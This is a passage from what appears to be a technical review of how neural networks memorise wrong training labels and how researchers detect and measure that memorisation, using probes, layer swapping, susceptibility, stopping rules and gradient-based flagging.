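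*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each pair's preference label is reversed. Its appendix reports how well this estimate ranked artificially flipped labels among hard-to-judge pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Pairs flipped | Ranking score | Mean estimate, flipped pairs | Mean estimate, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.293 | 0.074 | 0.275 |
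| 10% | 0.368 | 0.179 | 0.354 |
| 20% | 0.493 | 0.401 | 0.421 |
| 30% | 0.592 | 0.554 | 0.434 |

At the two lower rates, PLC-DPO assigned reversed pairs a lower probability of being reversed than the other pairs. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), it still had the highest mean win rate against ordinary DPO among the methods in its own evaluation. Its higher win rate is therefore very unlikely to have come from finding the wrong labels.

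The reliability-weighted method targets flipped pairs better than PLC-DPO. It shifts only 3 to 5% of the total weight to the reversed label, and 26 to 51% of that shift falls on flipped pairs, about twice what chance would give. PLC-DPO shifts about 11% and spreads it evenly. The two methods had similar win rates, and the reliability-weighted model beat a model trained by ordinary DPO on unflipped labels at every flip rate. The reliability-weighted method must therefore have some benefit unrelated to noise, so its win rate cannot measure resistance to wrong labels.

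Both diagnostics describe the weights a method gives to its training pairs, but the trained model may still have learned some of the flipped pairs. The counterpart of M would be the share of flipped training pairs on which the final model ranks the worse answer higher. The same share, measured on held-out flipped pairs, would serve as the chance level.

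## Evidence from inside the model

The memorised fraction, like test accuracy, depends only on a model's outputs. Two models that both label the football report Sport can still differ inside. For example, one may have learned the wrong label, Business, in its early layers and override it in later ones. Likewise, a model that outputs Business may compute Sport in an intermediate layer. Researchers look for such differences in a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

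Their most common tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of an input from the activations of a single layer. To look for clean labels inside a model fine-tuned on the noisy news collection, an experimenter would:

1. freeze the model so that its weights no longer change;
2. run the articles through it and store the activations of, say, the sixth layer (768 numbers per article in a model the size of BERT);
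3. train a linear classifier on the activations of some of the articles to predict their clean labels;
4. measure its accuracy on the remaining articles, separately for those whose observed labels are wrong.

If the probe assigns Sport to the football report while the model outputs Business, the sixth layer still contains information about the clean label. The logit lens is a variant that needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to the activations of an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between.

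### Correct labels inside networks that output wrong ones

Ketha and Ramaswamy built a probe for image networks that had fitted wrong labels. For each class, they took the activations of all training images with that observed label and found the directions that account for 99% of the variation, which requires no step-by-step training. The probe assigns a new image to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to the image's activations.

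When 72% of the labels were wrong, a simple network trained on MNIST scored 34% on clean test images, but the probe scored over 80% on its later layers. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the scores were 25% and about 75%. With 36% of the MNIST labels wrong, the probe also gave the true label for over 90% of the training images at a middle layer. Even if it was right about every correctly labelled image, it must have recovered the true label of at least 72% of the mislabelled ones.

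The probe used only the corrupted labels, but it could recover the clean ones because the correct class was still the most common among images with the same label. If 72% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, 28% of the images labelled "7" are sevens, and each other digit makes up 8%. Early stopping gave similar accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-100, the probe on at least one layer was more accurate than early stopping at corruption degrees below 60%.

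In a reverse experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy took networks trained only on true labels and built the probe from corrupted labels. In some cases, the probe reproduced a high share of the corrupted labels. The probe itself must have stored them, since the networks had never trained on them. A probe can therefore recover a wrong label from a layer even when the network has not memorised it.

Changing a network's activations and watching its output gives stronger evidence. Du and colleagues did this with their small transformers after the models had memorised the wrong answers. They first used the logit lens, which, just before the last layer of the addition model, gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The first digits of the two numbers are enough to determine the first digit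 of the sum about half the time, so the earlier layer may hold only a partial calculation. But when Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit of a corrupted sum, the model completed the other digits almost perfectly, although it had never seen the correct answer.

Du and colleagues ran a more direct test using the questions about invented people. A model answering "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" for the first time has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew, but it can repeat a memorised wrong answer from the question alone. The researchers removed the information about Drew and checked whether the memorised answer survived. They trained a linear probe to name the intermediate person from one layer's activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time. They then ran the later layers on the altered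 activations.

The probability of the memorised wrong answer fell substantially, though less than the probability of the correct answer to unseen questions. The models therefore produced the wrong answers partly through a calculation that those answers did not require. The size of the effect is less certain. A probe that distinguishes 20 people can rely on up to 20 directions, so three rounds could delete up to 60 of the 256 dimensions. The paper describes the comparison runs as deleting a single random or average direction, so some of the damage may come from deleting more dimensions.

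In the addition models, the wrong answers came from small changes to individual neurons. One neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model had memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the neuron's activation for that sum was 0.18 instead of 2.07, but its overall pattern was largely the same. Du and colleagues replaced the neuron activations of entire layers with those from a checkpoint saved before the model had memorised the errors. In the upper layers, this greatly weakened the memorised answers and left accuracy on unseen sums at 100%.

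In modular addition, researchers can extract the complete rule from a network that has fitted mostly wrong answers. The networks in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* have one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a weight for the first number and a weight for the second, and its output weights raise or lower the score of each of the 113 possible answers. After training, these weights rise and fall like a wave as the number goes from 0 to 112. If the neurons square their input, theory gives an exact solution, in which a neuron has the weights

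u_i = λ cos(2πωi/113 + φ_a), v_j = λ cos(2πωj/113 + φ_b), w_k = λ cos(2πωk/113 + φ_c),

with φ_a + φ_b = φ_c. Squaring the sum of the first two waves produces, among other terms, a wave in i + j. This lines up with the output wave when k is the correct answer.

Most of the experiments used networks that did not square their input, and no exact solution is known for these. Even so, the paper filtered them by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. The filtered network answered unseen sums almost perfectly, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. A second network made from the discarded parts still fitted the wrong answers but did poorly on unseen sums.

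The filter uses the knowledge that the rule consists of waves, but it does not set their phases. In a network trained with 30% noise, the phases satisfied φ_a + φ_b ≈ φ_c, as the theory requires, which is evidence that the filter does not supply the rule itself. A method that does not use the wave structure, keeping only the neurons with the largest possible effect on the output, improved accuracy far less than the filter did. This suggests that the rule is spread across neurons that also store wrong answers.

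Nobody knows of an equivalent wave pattern for sentiment or topics, so a fine-tuned text classifier would need a more general method. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts components of a model's weights by how sharply the loss curves along them, which requires no list of memorised examples. Editing the weights on this basis made models recite much less memorised text. The edit also made them worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, so it does not remove memorised errors cleanly, and the researchers did not design the method for wrong labels.

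Most of these networks started from random weights, but *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a related result for fine-tuned language models. It used probes to read the authorship of texts and measured their success by d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of two groups. For chats, d′ was 1.42 in the base model and between 1.32 and 1.45 after fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on correctly labelled news still misjudged the chats. Fine-tuning had left the information readable but changed how the model used it, and something similar could happen when the training labels are wrong.

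### Random labels as a measure of memorisation

To store a wrong label for one picture, a network has to tell that picture apart from similar ones. Becker and colleagues measure this ability with the arbitrary tags described earlier. They gave each of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images a tag drawn at random from 100,000 and attached the add-on, called a random-label head, beside the ordinary output layer. The head learns to predict the tags while the network trains only on the image classes. The head's errors update only its own weights, so the network cannot adapt to the tags.

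After 90 epochs, the head predicted about 70% of the tags correctly, compared with 0.001% for guessing. All the class labels were correct. The network was a vision transformer trained from scratch, so the result does not cover fine-tuning.

The head takes 768 features as input and has about 77 million weights, so it might be memorising the tags by itself. To check, Becker and colleagues saved the network after every epoch, froze each copy and trained a new head on it from scratch, with the same tags and the same amount of training each time. The head failed to learn the tags on the untrained network, and its accuracy stayed low on early copies. The signal therefore depends on features that the network learns during training. These features may not be specific to the training pictures, since a network that has learned to represent fine detail might also distinguish pictures it has never trained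 on. Training a head on tags for held-out pictures would show whether the features are specific to the training pictures.

While the head keeps learning to predict the tags, the regulariser built on it trains the network to make them unreadable to the head. If the head gives a picture's tag the probability p, the regulariser adds −λ log(1 − p) to the network's loss. This term is near zero when the head cannot predict the tag and grows without limit as p approaches 1. (The paper prints the term without the minus sign, which would reward the network for making the tag easier to predict, but its results fit the intended version.)

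The 1.5-point gain on ImageNet disappeared when Becker and colleagues reshuffled the tags every epoch, so that the head had nothing to learn. On CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced accuracy less on a version without the near-copies of training images found in the test set. They therefore attribute part of the accuracy loss to these copies, which memorisation helps a model classify.

Becker and colleagues repeated the earlier ImageNet experiment with 10% wrong labels, using label smoothing, dropout and weight decay in place of the penalty. As they strengthened each method, tag accuracy at the last layer fell along with accuracy on the wrong labels, and strong weight decay brought both close to 0%. For these methods, both the outputs and the last layer's activations indicate less memorisation.

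However, a head can miss a signal elsewhere in the network. Penalising the last of the 12 layers made the tags easier to read in layers 2 to 6. Penalising all 12 layers made the tags unreadable at the end of every layer without improving test accuracy, and heads placed inside the layers still found a signal in the last four. Even at a penalised layer, the signal may not disappear completely. When Becker and colleagues froze a penalised network and trained a new head on it with the same tags, the head reached 14.65%, far below 70% but far above chance.

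Their only text experiment trained RoBERTa-base on questions from Yahoo! Answers for 50 epochs, a setup that closely resembles fine-tuning. Tag accuracy peaked at layer 7 and fell towards the output, whereas in the image network it rose with depth. A penalty on the last layer reduced tag accuracy at every layer, with no sign of a shift to other layers, but did not improve test accuracy. Using a head on the last layer alone would have underestimated how much information the model held about individual texts.

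### Which layers hold the wrong labels

In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) looked for memorised wrong labels in fine-tuned language models. They randomly changed 15% of the training labels in each of 12 text classification tasks, then fine-tuned four pre-trained 12-layer models (BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) for 50 epochs.

They used four techniques to find the layers responsible for the memorisation. In layer swapping, they replaced some layers with the same layers from a copy of the model trained on the original labels, then counted how many wrong labels the model no longer gave. In layer retraining, they reset the chosen layers to their pre-trained weights and trained them for five epochs on correctly labelled examples, with the other layers frozen. They also measured which layers would change most if the model had to forget the wrong labels, and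 trained probes to recognise mislabelled examples.

Dankers and Titov first tested the techniques on models in which they had allowed the task with wrong labels to change only two chosen layers, so they knew which layers the techniques should find. Swapping and retraining found these layers almost every time. The probes and the gradient measure ranked one of them first slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The swapping and retraining results therefore deserve more weight, although this test suits them particularly well.

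In the real models, no single layer held the wrong labels. For most combinations of model and task, changing one layer reversed less than 15% of them. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, reversing all of them required changing 7 to 10 layers. The table gives the effect of replacing half of the OPT model's layers in these two tasks, where a value of 1 is the effect of replacing all 12.

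| Task | Technique | Layers 1–6 replaced | Layers 7–12 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | swapping | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | retraining | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | swapping | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | retraining | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The lower layers matter more in every row. Dankers and Titov reset the upper half of the RTE model and retrained that half on correct labels only, yet the model still gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorised. The lower half must already have moved those examples towards the wrong class. Retraining a model's top layers on clean data could therefore do little to repair it.

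To see this movement, Dankers and Titov computed the centre of each class's activations at every layer and located each mislabelled example on the line between the centres of its correct and wrong classes. The examples moved gradually through the layers from the correct class's centre to the wrong one's. They crossed the midpoint at later layers in tasks that the models generalised better (the rank correlation with validation performance was 0.70). Wrong labels on an easy topic task therefore depend more on the upper layers than wrong labels on a hard inference task.

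*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* seems to point the other way. It compared models fine-tuned on clean and noisy data using centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and scale. The early layers were very similar, while the later layers, which hold more information about the task, generally differed more. Flipped labels caused larger differences than spelling or grammar errors in the input.

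The similarity score measures how much a layer changed. Swapping layers detects the consequences further up the model, which can be large even when the change in an early layer is small. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also used test inputs, so its scores describe how wrong labels altered the model's general processing and cannot locate individual memorised labels. The experiments of Dankers and Titov are better evidence for locating those labels, but they cover only random label changes and, apart from one follow-up with 1.3 billion weights, models of at most about 160 million weights.

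### Correct outputs with a trace left inside

A robust method might produce a model that gives the clean label for the football report but still retains some information about the wrong label, Business. Dankers and Titov warn that changing a model's weights in one place need not erase a memorised label, even when the output becomes correct again. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found that activations shifted even for test inputs whose predictions the noise had not changed. Such a shift could have many causes, however, so it is weak evidence that the model has memorised any particular wrong label.

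Membership tests come closest to looking for traces of this kind. They guess from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training set, usually by relying on the lower losses that models give to examples they trained on. Suppose a model trained with a robust method gives the football report a probability of 0.90 for Sport and 0.08 for Business, while a model that never trained on the report gives Business 0.02. Under the memorised fraction, the report counts as a success for both models. But the loss on the label Business is 2.5 for the first model and 3.9 for the second, and a membership test could use this difference.

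*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) gave 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images random wrong labels and found the resulting models easier to attack. Larger shares of wrong labels made them even more vulnerable. This suggests that wrong labels leave detectable traces, but these models were trained without protection.

*Memorization in NLP Fine-Tuning Methods* (Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning a whole language model, only its output head, or small adapters, using membership tests and attempts to extract training text. Head-only fine-tuning was the most vulnerable, and adapters appeared less vulnerable to known extraction attacks. Training fewer weights therefore does not always make a model less vulnerable, so parameter count alone may not explain why LoRA resists wrong labels.

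Becker and colleagues tested whether their regulariser hides which images a network was trained on. They sorted the network's logits by size and fed them to a small classifier, which identified training images 64.27% of the time without the regulariser and 62.27% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. The regulariser that improved test accuracy most therefore removed only a small part of this signal. Sorting also discards which class each logit belongs to, so the test could not have detected a particular wrong label.

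A positive result does not prove that the model memorised that particular example. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often mistake close neighbours of a training example for training examples, and concluded that the tests can identify memorised groups but not reliably the exact examples. Similarly, if a sports team is wrongly labelled as a location, a model that had learned the error from other teams would give the wrong label a low loss for this team too. Membership tests therefore need held-out examples with the same kind of error, as the memorised fraction does.

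It is also unclear whether a membership signal reflects stored information or only the way the output layers use it. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) investigates this in language models by training a membership probe at each layer.

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model with a robust loss, a method that filters examples or a parameter-efficient method, and then searched its layers for the wrong labels it no longer outputs. Any traces of those labels should differ by method. Co-teaching could leave traces of a discarded example only from epochs in which the networks still trained on it, while generalised cross-entropy could leave traces throughout training. With LoRA, traces can only be in the adapter or the classification layer.

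An experimenter could test for traces without training a probe, which avoids the danger that the probe does the memorising:

1. Corrupt the same 2,000 articles twice, with a different wrong label each time, so that the football report is labelled Business in one version and World in the other.
2. Fine-tune one model on each version with the robust method and the same random seed.
3. Select the corrupted articles for which both models output the clean label.
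4. Apply each model's output layer to the activations of its earlier layers, and compare the scores of the two wrong labels.

If the model trained on Business consistently gives Business a higher score than the other model does, and the other model consistently gives World a higher score, the wrong labels have affected the models. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence of no effect, because the output layer can only read information stored in the form it uses. A trained probe might detect more, but it would need to be tested on articles left out of its training.

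Even a clear trace would not show that the model uses it. Probes show what information can be read from a layer, but later layers may ignore it. One test is to delete the trace, as Du and colleagues did with the intermediate person, and see whether the outputs change. Another is to continue fine-tuning both models without the robust method, using the labels from the first version. If the model originally trained on those labels learns them in fewer steps than the other model, the robust method had hidden some of the memorisation it seemed to prevent.

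## Measuring memorisation when the wrong labels are unknown

Computing the memorised fraction, M, requires knowing which labels are wrong, and for most real training sets nobody knows. The direct remedy is for people to check a random sample of the labels. If they find 50 wrong labels among 1,000, they can compute M from those 50 examples, but an M of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Researchers have looked for methods that need less manual checking and have tested most of them on data with known noise.

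### Testing a model with random labels

Forouzesh and colleagues measure how readily a model would fit new wrong labels. They call the measure susceptibility. It works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training inputs and give each one a label drawn at random from all the classes.
2. Train the model on its own training set for an epoch, as usual.
3. Compute the model's loss on the random batch.
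4. Copy the model, train the copy for a single step on the random batch, and compute the copy's loss on the same batch.
5. Record how far the loss fell, discard the copy, and return to step 2.

Susceptibility at epoch t is the average of the t falls in loss recorded so far. Averaging matters because many training schedules reduce the learning rate almost to zero near the end, when a single step would hardly change any model's loss.

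The idea rests on an experiment in which researchers trained two image networks of the same design on a picture of a deer labelled "cat". One network had already learned CIFAR-10 from correct labels and had a test accuracy of 95.36%. The other had learned it with half the labels redrawn at random and had a test accuracy of 58.35%. The more accurate network took 99 steps to adopt the wrong label, and the other took two. When the new picture had a correct label, the more accurate networks typically learned it faster, so slow learning alone does not explain their resistance to wrong labels.

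Forouzesh and colleagues compared susceptibility with M across many image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with half the labels redrawn, and found a correlation of 0.884. The correlation was only 0.636 across versions of one small network trained without regularisation, with mixup or with a robust loss. This second comparison is closer to the question of whether a robust method reduces memorisation.

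Low susceptibility, like a low M, is a good sign only if the model has learned something. The researchers therefore combined susceptibility with training accuracy, grouping the networks by whether they were above or below average on each. The table gives each group's mean accuracy on clean test images.

| | Low susceptibility | High susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| High training accuracy | 76.0% | 70.6% |
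| Low training accuracy | 52.5% | 58.2% |

Choosing networks by their true M and clean fit gave 77.9%, so little was lost by not knowing the clean labels.

Forouzesh and colleagues also compared their method with a validation set that has noisy labels. With 128 examples, their method had a rank correlation of 0.890 with clean test accuracy, against 0.458 for noisy validation. With 10,000 examples, noisy validation did better, at 0.956 against 0.914. But their method first discards about half the networks for high susceptibility, and its correlations cover only the rest, so the comparison may favour it. Its clearer advantage is that it assesses memorisation, which a validation set cannot reveal. At 10% label noise, some networks had memorised every wrong label and still had high test accuracy.

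The theoretical support comes from a very wide network with one hidden layer. It trains for k steps on its training labels and then for m steps on random labels for the same inputs. The more error it still has on the random labels, the better it has resisted them. The part of this error that depends on the training labels is about

½ Σ_i p_i² [1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^k]² (1 − ηλ_i)^{2m},

where each i is a pattern in the inputs, λ_i is the speed at which the network learns it, p_i is how strongly the training labels follow it, and η is the learning rate. Correct labels mostly follow patterns that the network learns quickly, while random labels follow all patterns about equally. After moderate training, the square bracket is large only for the quick patterns, so the sum is larger for a network trained on correct labels. Forouzesh and colleagues confirmed this numerically, using MNIST and other data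 sets, but did not prove it for every training length.

The formula gives the opposite result for a network that has trained long enough to fit every label. Each term in square brackets is then 1, and the remaining factor is smallest for the patterns the network learns quickly, because it also unlearns them quickly. The theory therefore supports the measure for partly trained networks, but not for those that have memorised every label.

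Evidence on real errors is indirect. Clothing-1M contains a million pictures of clothes, labelled from the text beside them. Among networks with high training accuracy on this set, those with low susceptibility averaged 61.8% on clean test images, and those with high susceptibility averaged 57.9%. Results on two other sets with real errors were similar. The researchers did not compute M on any of the three sets, so the results show that susceptibility helps in choosing a model, but not whether it tracks the memorisation of real errors.

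This is doubtful because susceptibility, like the random-label heads, concerns a network's capacity to store arbitrary labels. A model that has learned from its annotators to label sports teams as locations may still resist random labels, in which case it would have low susceptibility and a high M.

Generalised cross-entropy, a robust loss, shrinks the gradient for labels to which the model assigns low probability, and a confident model assigns low probability to most random labels. If step 4 used this loss, the copy would barely change, and susceptibility would be low even for a model that had memorised its training labels. Experimenters comparing methods should therefore use plain cross-entropy and the same learning rate in step 4 for every method. Because susceptibility is a fall in loss, it can rank models but cannot give the share of wrong labels that each has memorised.

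### Planting wrong labels on purpose

Deliberately adding wrong labels makes it possible to measure the share that a model memorises. In a news collection with an unknown number of errors, an experimenter could change 200 of the 10,000 labels at random, keep a list of the changes, and compute M on those 200 articles after every epoch. An M of 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Changing more labels would narrow the margin but corrupt more of the training data.

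Planted errors probably understate the memorisation of real ones, because models can learn real errors earlier than random ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tested two kinds of simulated error by fine-tuning a pre-trained image model on pictures of 1,000 species with 40% wrong labels. In one set of runs the wrong label named a random species, and in the other it named a particular related species.

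| Wrong labels that the model repeated | Epoch 2 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random species | 0.2% | 5.2% | 98.6% |
| Related species | 22.6% | 59.6% | 95.1% |

Part of the difference is ordinary confusion between similar species, which raises the chance level. Even so, someone who planted random labels and stopped after two epochs would have concluded that the model had memorised almost nothing, although by then it would already have repeated more than a fifth of the plausible errors.

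Planting errors that match how often annotators confuse particular classes only partly solves the problem, because XLM-RoBERTa learned such errors much later than real ones. Planted errors are more useful for comparing how well two methods resist random errors on the same data.

A related technique, perturbed model validation, uses training accuracy instead of M. The experimenter replaces 25% of the labels with random ones, trains a second model, and measures how far training accuracy falls. Accuracy should fall further for a model that mostly learns patterns than for one that memorises whatever labels it is given. This assumes that the original labels are correct. Forouzesh and colleagues tested the technique with ten network designs on CIFAR-10, with half the labels already redrawn. The fall in accuracy should have correlated negatively with M, but the correlation was slightly positive.

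### Suspect labels from the training loss

If a model has not yet memorised the wrong labels, its losses can identify them. Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CoNLL-2003 for four epochs, which takes it into the settling phase, and recorded the loss of each training example. They then split the losses into two groups at the threshold that minimises the sum of squared distances between each loss and its group's mean. They treated examples above the threshold as mislabelled.

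With 10% of the labels shuffled, 92.2% of the examples this detector flagged were mislabelled, and it found 95.9% of the mislabelled examples, for an F1 score of 94.0%. With 50% shuffled, F1 was 97.9%. The detector doesn't need clean labels or the noise rate. But it always divides the data into two groups, so on a correctly labelled set it would presumably flag the hardest examples.

A small group of mislabelled examples had low losses, perhaps because BERT had already memorised them. This limits the detector's use for measuring memorisation. If a model has memorised 20% of the wrong labels by the fourth epoch and the detector misses exactly those, M computed on the flagged examples would start at zero instead of its true value of 20%.

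The signal can also fade as training goes on. Baygorrea and Gomes ranked MNIST images by average loss and computed how often a mislabelled image ranked above a correctly labelled one; guessing would give 0.5. Over the first ten epochs, before much memorisation, this score was between 0.977 and 0.999 for noise rates from 20% to 80%. Over the first 50 epochs, it was 0.998 with 20% noise but only 0.722 with 80%.

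When a model learns errors from the start, its losses on wrong and correct labels may fall together, with no early period in which they separate. This largely happened with BERT on the rule-labelled Hausa headlines. Human errors do not always have this effect. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on a set of labels from CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by crowd workers. About 40% of the labels in the set were wrong. The loss had a ranking score of 0.980 after two epochs and 0.757 after 40 epochs, when the model had memorised 99% of the wrong labels.

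### Stopping rules that need no clean data

Someone who only wants to avoid memorisation may not need to measure it if they have a reliable signal for when to stop training. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules on their small MNIST networks. One is noisy validation, the early stopping on noisy held-out labels described earlier. Label Wave, from *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025), needs no held-out data. It tracks the share of training examples whose predicted class changes between checks. This share falls while the network learns general patterns and rises again when it begins to memorise, so the rule stops training at the first minimum.

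Baygorrea and Gomes also tested their own rule for when to stop training, based on the statistical complexity of the predictions. A prediction's statistical complexity is its entropy multiplied by its squared distance from a uniform guess, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is zero when the network gives all classes equal probability and when it gives one class a probability of 1, so the average over the training set rises and then falls as training proceeds. The rule stops training when this average peaks.

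The table gives the points of clean test accuracy lost compared with stopping at the best epoch.

| Stopping rule | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 200 epochs | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss stops falling | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak of complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Noisy validation, 500 images | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
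| Label Wave | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Stopping when the training loss levelled off was hardly better than training to the end, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorises. The complexity rule failed at high noise rates because its peak came later as noise increased, while the best test accuracy came earlier. With 20% noise, the peak came at about epoch 4 and the best test accuracy at about epoch 6. With 80% noise, the peak came at epoch 32 and the best test accuracy at epoch 3. When most labels are wrong, the network becomes confident mainly by fitting them, so the peak comes after test accuracy has passed its best.

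Label Wave did best overall. The settings in the table were chosen using clean labels, but a version that smooths the share over three checks lost at most 3.0 points. When every wrong label was the next digit up, Label Wave lost 0.9 points on average, noisy validation with 1,000 images lost 0.7, and the complexity rule lost 4.7.

None of these experiments involved real errors or fine-tuned models. If a model learns its annotators' mistakes in the first epoch, its predictions may settle on those mistakes as quickly as on the correct labels, and the number of changing predictions would not reveal the memorisation. Noisy validation is also less useful for such errors. If Label Wave checked once per epoch, it would produce only two or three values during three epochs of fine-tuning. The original method checks after a set number of training steps, which suits short training better.

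### Finding wrong labels in a finished model

Once a model has memorised its wrong labels, its losses and predictions barely distinguish them from correct ones. In November 2026, Li and colleagues published a method that uses gradients instead and needs only the trained model and its labelled training examples.

For each example, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to certain weights in the model's last four blocks. It takes the absolute size of each number in the gradient and divides by their total. The result, called an allocation, describes where in the network the example calls for changes, regardless of how large they are. This matters because the gradient for a label y is

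−(1 − p_y) × the gradient of (z_y − Σ_{c≠y} r_c z_c),

where p_y is the probability of the label, z_c is the logit of class c, and r_c is that class's share of the remaining probability. Memorising a label brings 1 − p_y close to zero, which shrinks the whole gradient, but the division cancels this factor. Suppose a model has memorised the label Business for the football report and gives it a probability of 0.999. The gradient is tiny, but its allocation still depends on the article's content and on the label's relation to the other classes.

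The method then averages the allocations of all examples with the same observed label to get a profile of each class. For each example, it finds the other class whose profile is most similar to the example's allocation, and recomputes the allocation as if that class were the label. If the example fits its new class better than its old one, the method flags it. The method should flag the football report because, when relabelled Sport, it resembles the other sports reports. The share of flagged examples is the estimated noise rate.

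Li and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained image models for 40 epochs on 11 noisy sets of labels each, until the models had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. The method's average ranking score was 0.949, while the alternatives that use only the finished model scored between 0.73 and 0.89. The table shows how well the method counted wrong labels for one of the models, compared with counting the examples on which the prediction differs from the label.

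| Training labels | Truly wrong | Prediction differs, epoch 2 | Prediction differs, epoch 40 | Flagged, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, human, mild | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, human, worst | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform noise | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100, correct | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
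| CIFAR-100, human | 41.3% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

After two epochs, counting disagreements was enough on CIFAR-10. After 40 epochs, only the gradient method found a substantial share of the errors. Its estimates were too low, but on these data sets at least 93% of the flagged labels were wrong on average. When Li and colleagues removed the flagged examples and trained again, test accuracy rose in all 22 settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of examples at random changed it by less than two points.

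The flags can also put a lower limit on memorisation. If the method flags 1,500 articles, 95% of them correctly, and the model predicts the observed label for 1,400 of them, then the model repeats at least 1,325 wrong labels. To compare a robust method with ordinary fine-tuning, an experimenter should score both models on the same list of flagged examples, because each model would produce a different list. Li and colleagues tested only models trained with plain cross-entropy, so it is unknown how well the method works on robustly trained models.

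Most of the errors it misses are plausible. On CIFAR-100, it found 54% of the human errors that confused unrelated classes and 28% of those that confused similar ones, such as two kinds of tree. Among the 1,000 species, it found 97% of the random wrong labels and 49% of the wrong labels that named a related species. An M computed from its flags would therefore mostly describe errors that are easy to recognise.

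Confident learning, the usual alternative, trains four extra models, each on three-quarters of the data, and compares their predictions with the labels of the remaining quarter. Its estimates of the noise rate averaged 93% of the true rate, compared with 74% for the gradient method, but more of the labels it flagged were actually correct (15% compared with 6%). It also did much worse when 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong and named a similar class, with a ranking score of 0.691 compared with 0.935, probably because the extra models learn to confuse similar classes from their training examples and make the same mistake on the held-out ones.

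Results on text were much weaker. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders and Qwen3, a decoder with 1.7 billion weights, on news topics labelled by people. They also fine-tuned the encoders on three tasks with randomly flipped labels. The average ranking score was 0.723. The table gives the estimates for finished models, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Task | Truly wrong | Flagged | Ranking score |
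|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | news topics, human errors | 37.4% | 0.8% | 0.765 |
| DeBERTa | news topics, human errors | 37.4% | 2.6% | 0.716 |
| Qwen3 | news topics, human errors | 37.4% | 6.3% | 0.775 |
| RoBERTa | film reviews, random flips | 39.4% | 9.9% | 0.661 |
| DeBERTa | whether one text follows from another, random flips | 40.1% | 12.2% | 0.816 |

One possible reason is that these tasks have only two to four classes. The mislabelled examples in a class then come from only one to three other classes and make up a large part of its profile, whereas under uniform noise on CIFAR-10 they come from nine.

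The estimated share of wrong labels also depends on how much the model has memorised. In a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, 38.8% of the labels were wrong. In three of five runs, RoBERTa did not fit the wrong labels, and the method flagged between 34% and 47% of the examples. In the other two runs, it flagged 2.3% and 3.6%. So when a text model has nearly perfect training accuracy, an estimate of 2% could mean either that the data are almost clean or that more than a third of the labels are wrong.
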